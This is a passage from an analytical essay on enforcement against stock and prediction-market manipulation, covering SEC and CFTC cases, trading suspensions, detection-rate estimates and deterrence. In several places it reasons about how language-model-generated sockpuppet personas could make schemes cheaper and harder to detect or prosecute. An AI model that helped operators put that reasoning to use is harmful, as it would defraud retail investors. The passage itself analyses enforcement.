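The largest of these cases by dollar amount involved no sockpuppets. In December 2022, the SEC and the Justice Department charged eight men with manipulating stocks through social media. Ott (2022) reported in *Social media influencers are charged* that they had more than 1.5 million Twitter followers between them. According to the SEC, seven of them bought stocks, encouraged followers to buy by posting price targets or saying they were buying or holding, and then sold without having disclosed that they planned to. The eighth co-hosted a podcast that presented the others as experts. The profits were about $100 million according to the SEC and $114 million according to the indictment, roughly 400 times what Jonathan Lebed made.

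One defendant pleaded guilty in March 2023. The others deny the charges, and the Justice Department's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al* lists the case as pending.

Since then, the courts have mostly considered whether the alleged conduct counts as fraud. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli* that depriving someone of useful economic information is not enough for a federal fraud conviction, because the fraud statutes protect only money and property. The trial judge applied this ruling and dismissed the indictment in March 2024. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he reasoned that the promoters had deprived followers only of accurate information about how the promoters planned to trade.

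A federal appeals court reversed the trial judge in October 2025. Engelhardt (2025), in *United States v. Constantinescu*, wrote for the court that the indictment described people who were tricked into paying for shares, which is a loss of property. The promoters also argued that they had meant to make a profit, not to hurt anyone. In response, the court cited a newer Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis*, under which a fraud doesn't have to leave the victim worse off. Followers who received shares at the market price can therefore still be victims.

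The court assumed for the appeal that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether they were. Matlock, a defendant, writes in *Case Status* that the case had a new judge and no trial date as of April 2026. He argues that securities fraud requires a false statement about the company or the security itself, and that the indictment quotes only opinions, such as hopes about the price, and statements about the promoters' own positions.

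If that argument won, it could matter a good deal for generated personas. The NEI Webworld group invented a takeover, which is clearly a false statement about a company. Lebed's prediction of $20 "very soon" was closer to an opinion. A language model can write hundreds of enthusiastic opinions that contain no false statement about the company, so that the only lie is that hundreds of people hold them. Matlock also says the government conceded in the appeal that it would not prosecute someone who publicly calls a stock "worth a ton" and then sells, though he has an obvious interest in reading that concession broadly.

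Civil cases may be easier to win. In June 2026, a New York federal judge refused a new trial to a penny-stock trader found liable for a $2.5 million *scalping* scheme, according to Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*. Scalping means recommending a stock while secretly planning to sell it. The judge found that the SEC had plenty of evidence.

### Suspensions since 2025

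In September 2025 the SEC resumed trading suspensions, this time for stocks on the major exchanges. One of the first was QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong digital marketing company. Its share price had stayed between $1 and $4 for a year, then jumped to $207 and dropped to $71 within a week. The SEC's *Trading Suspensions* (2025) cited potential manipulation through recommendations by "unknown persons" on social media. The company had also just announced a cryptocurrency strategy, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026), so some buyers may have been reacting to real news.

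By late April 2026, the SEC had suspended 14 companies in nearly identical orders. According to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026), all were microcaps with headquarters in Asia that had listed in the United States within the previous two years and raised $5 million to $15 million. Thirteen had first sold shares at $4. Most of the pump-and-dump cases in Renault's count involved stocks outside the major exchanges, but these companies were on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, so a major listing evidently doesn't make a small company's share price hard to move.

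The SEC's orders expired after ten business days, but the exchanges kept trading in all 14 stocks halted while they asked for more information. None had resumed trading by the time Cooley wrote. In February, Nasdaq proposed a rule that would let it delist a suspended company even if outsiders with no known connection to the company had caused the unusual trading. Nasdaq reasons that a stock that outsiders can manipulate may be too illiquid to list.

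Halting trading in a stock hurts a company that did nothing wrong, as well as anyone who bought because of the messages and now can't sell. All 14 companies denied involvement, and shareholders have sued two of them, partly for failing to warn investors about manipulation. (Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, naturally stresses their side.) The harm to the operator depends on timing. The SEC halted trading in some of these stocks while they were still rising and in others after the price had started to fall, when an operator might already have sold.

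Trading suspensions are especially useful against generated personas because the SEC needs to see only a suspicious price and a burst of recommendations, whether a person or a model wrote them. But a suspension by itself doesn't punish anyone. The SEC also has an initiative on foreign companies that covers the auditors and underwriters who help them list, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Trading Suspensions of QMMM*. Those firms are easier to find than the anonymous people posting.

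Further suspensions followed in June and October 2026, Newsroom America reported, without giving the reasons.

The SEC's newest cases against chat-group schemes resemble OPCOPRO more than Lebed. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) describes "boosters" who promoted fake AI stock-trading schemes that cost hundreds of investors more than $15 million. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) covers a complaint, possibly from the same group of cases, against two shell entities that allegedly impersonated advisers from well-known firms on WhatsApp and took $12.5 million from over 300 people. The boosters might be sockpuppets, but the trading in these schemes was fake, so the boosters had no real price to move.

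### Why case counts mislead

The number of cases depends on how hard regulators look as well as on how much manipulation there is. *Market manipulation 3.0* (Capelle-Blancard and Renault, 2018) cites a count of only 159 pump-and-dump cases from 1980 to 2002. Frieder and Zittrain found spam touting more than 500 stocks in 19 months, over three times the number of cases Renault counted in 14 years. The comparison is loose, because one case can cover several stocks and some of the spam disclosed who had paid for it. Still, the SEC probably did not catch most of the manipulation.

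Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample of all manipulation. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) criticize earlier research for overlooking this bias and illustrate it with a hypothetical example.

Suppose regulators catch 9 of the 10 manipulators in a group of 50 people with a low IQ, but only 1 of the 10 in a group of 50 people with a high IQ. Someone who looked only at the enforcement cases would count 10 manipulators instead of 20 and conclude that people with a low IQ are nine times as likely to manipulate.

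To correct this, a researcher needs something that predicts who manipulates but not who gets caught. In the example, willingness to take risks is such a predictor. In the low-IQ group, where regulators catch nearly everyone, 9 of the 10 risk-takers are manipulators. The high-IQ group also has 10 risk-takers, so it probably has about 9 manipulators too, although regulators caught only one. The new estimate is 18 manipulators, close to the true 20.

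Enforcement cases could make the use of language models look rare even if it is common. Regulators may mostly catch operators who keep pasting the same message and miss those who use a model to vary their wording.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš applied a more elaborate version of this method to *closing price manipulation*, trading aggressively at the end of the day to change a stock's final price. Fund managers sometimes do this to make their results look better. Using prosecuted cases from four US and Canadian exchanges, they estimated that about 1 percent of closing prices are manipulated and that regulators prosecute about 0.3 percent of instances, with another 308 to 326 going undetected or unprosecuted for each one prosecuted.

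This is the best available estimate of how much manipulation regulators catch, but it is only a rough guide to message-board schemes. A pump and dump is probably easier to notice than a late purchase, because planted messages are public and have to attract attention, while a late purchase can pass for ordinary trading. The estimate also assumes that some variables affect manipulation but not detection, or the other way round, and nobody can check it against a full list of manipulators.

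Someone who manipulates prices repeatedly also faces a higher chance of prosecution than the chance per instance. If each instance carried an independent 0.3 percent risk, someone who manipulated 100 closing prices would have about a 26 percent chance of being prosecuted at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because investigators who catch one trader go through that person's records and find more instances, which concentrates the prosecuted instances among fewer people.

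Whether manipulation is profitable depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If that chance were 0.3 percent instead of the 5 percent in the earlier example, the expected penalty would fall from $2,000 to $120. The chance would then have to rise sixfold, to about 1.8 percent, to offset the money a language model saves on messages.

### What proved the cases

Trading records tied Lebed and the NEI group to their messages. The evidence in other complaints varies more, mainly because the SEC often has to prove something other than who wrote a message.

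| Case | What the defendants allegedly hid | Evidence the SEC described |
|---|---|---|
| RumorSearch.com (2001) | Payment for promoting a stock | 95,000 shares received, 66,500 of them sold for a profit of $315,848 |
| iBIZ Technology (2001) | Payment to an "independent" analyst | An agreement to pay the analyst 200,000 shares |
| PinkMonkey.com (2001) | Poor business prospects | The company's own projections and its $30 in sales |
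| Three stock-picking websites (2001) | Invented testimonials | Nearly identical wording on all three sites |
| Social media promoters (2022) | Plans to sell | Their sales and recorded conversations |

Payments and trades mattered most as evidence where a promoter pretended to be neutral, as a sockpuppet does. In the other cases, the SEC compared a public claim with a company's private records. Copied wording was important in only one of the nine sets of cases in the 2001 sweep. A language model could easily have written different testimonials for each website, but it couldn't have changed RumorSearch's share sales.

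The promoters charged in 2022 had well-known accounts, so the SEC didn't have to find out who ran them, but it did need evidence of their intent. *SEC says social media influencers used Twitter and Discord to manipulate stocks* reports that the complaint cites recorded voice chats. In one, the man who later pleaded guilty allegedly said that the group was robbing "idiots of their money". Members of a group have to talk to each other, and one of them may keep a recording. A single operator who replaces the other members with generated personas has fewer accomplices who could testify. This is one way language models might lower the chance of a conviction without changing the trading records.

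False names don't always protect an operator. In the 2015 case, one of the three men allegedly managed brokerage accounts under many aliases, and the SEC still identified him, though its announcement doesn't explain how. In the 2025 suspensions, by contrast, the SEC had the messages and the prices, but its orders named nobody.

### Did enforcement reduce manipulation?

The 2007 suspensions have the most direct evidence of an effect. The SEC later quoted a private internet security company's report that stock spam had fallen by 30 percent. The company attributed the drop to the suspensions making spam less profitable. This is plausible because a spammer can't sell a frozen stock, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better spam filters or spammers switching to more lucrative products. Even if the suspensions did reduce spam, they may not have reduced manipulation,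 because operators could have moved to other ways of promoting stocks.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that larger government budgets for regulation increased prosecutions and deterred closing price manipulation. Their evidence is stronger than a single before-and-after figure because their method tries to separate manipulation from detection. It suggests that regulators can change manipulators' behavior even though they catch very few of them. It doesn't show how much a given case or fine deters manipulation.

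The effect of the SEC's sweeps is harder to judge because they ended around the same time as the dot-com boom. The crash would have left fewer people eager to buy unknown internet stocks even if the SEC had done nothing.

SEC enforcement is shrinking by the usual measures. The agency brought 348 actions in the fiscal year ending in September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). That was 22 percent fewer actions than the year before (Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*). These totals cover every kind of securities violation. The SEC says it doesn't measure success by the number of cases, which is reasonable, but an operator deciding whether to risk a scheme might still notice the decline.

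Penalties also come late. In December 2021 the SEC sued a former stockbroker over penny-stock schemes that ran from 2012 to 2016 and used an offshore trading platform. A court in Massachusetts entered the final judgment in April 2026. The SEC's *Geoffrey Allen Wall* (2026) reports that he agreed, without admitting anything, to give up $3.2 million in profits and pay $1.1 million in interest. He also accepted a permanent ban on penny-stock offerings. The judgment, like Lebed's settlement, lists no fine.

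### Prediction markets

Contracts on Kalshi and on Polymarket's US exchange are derivatives under federal law, so the CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation there much as the SEC does with stocks. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits wash trading and attempts to manipulate a price. Since 2010 it has also prohibited deceptive schemes connected with a contract, and the CFTC modeled its rule against such schemes on the SEC's main antifraud rule. An operator who bought contracts, planted false messages and then sold the contracts to people who believed the messages would appear to violate the CFTC's rule.

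Proving price manipulation is harder. Traditionally, the CFTC has had to show that a trader was able to influence the price, intended to do so, and caused an *artificial* price, meaning one that supply and demand would not have produced. In an election market, nobody knows whether the right price was 50 or 55 cents. Rasooly and Rozzi could measure the effect of their own bets only because they had a control group of markets, which a prosecutor will not have. A case over a planted message is simpler, because the CFTC can prove that a statement was false without knowing the correct probability.

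The agency has little experience with related cases. In 2018 it brought what it presented as an insider-trading case under its newer powers against EOX Holdings and one of the firm's employees. A jury imposed a $6.5 million penalty for a violation of another trading rule. In January 2024 an appeals court reversed that verdict, as BCLP's *First "insider trading" case goes from bad to worse for CFTC* (2024) recounts.

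The CFTC has become more accepting of prediction markets. It tried to keep election contracts off Kalshi but lost in court in 2024, dropped its appeal in May 2025, and in early 2026 withdrew a proposed rule that would have banned such contracts. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets still considers them illegal, since the law lets regulators ban contracts contrary to the public interest, Michigan Public reports. A ban would remove the target of manipulation without anyone having to catch the manipulators.

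Most of the cases that became public in 2026 involved insider trading. Michigan Public lists a special forces soldier who bet on the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump's teleprompter operator, who profited from knowing the prepared remarks. It also lists the former congressman George Santos, who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. Santos could decide the outcome himself, which is worse than knowing it in advance. None of the three needed fake accounts. An insider wants to buy before anyone else notices, and a crowd of fake accounts would draw attention to the market and raise the price.

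This doesn't show that sockpuppets are rare on these markets, because insider trading may be easier to catch. Research by Putniņš and others, described in the University of Technology Sydney's *How much insider trading really happens in US stock markets?*, estimates that there is at least four times as much insider trading in US stocks as regulators prosecute. For closing price manipulation, the ratio was more than 300. The two studies count slightly different things, but the gap is large. An exchange that knows who its customers are can check whether a winning trader worked for the campaign in question. To find sockpuppets, it would have to connect trades on its own site with posts on X or Discord, which belong to other companies.

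On Polymarket's overseas exchange, where trades are public but traders are anonymous, outsiders can often spot a suspicious wallet sooner than on Kalshi. They still need a payment record, a careless message or a witness to link the wallet to a person.

US authorities can charge people who live abroad, as they did in the 2015 case, but they then depend on other governments to arrest them or seize their money. Language models may make schemes run from abroad more common, because a foreign operator no longer needs fluent English writers to pass as a local investor. These operators would face a lower *c*, which could be worth far more to them than the saving on *m*.

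Most of this law does not cover forecasting sites. Nobody buys or sells contracts on Metaculus, so the CFTC has no market to police. Using fake accounts to move a forecast breaks the site's rules but not necessarily any law. Lying to win a cash prize might be ordinary fraud, but an operator who only wants to change the published number would probably only lose the accounts.
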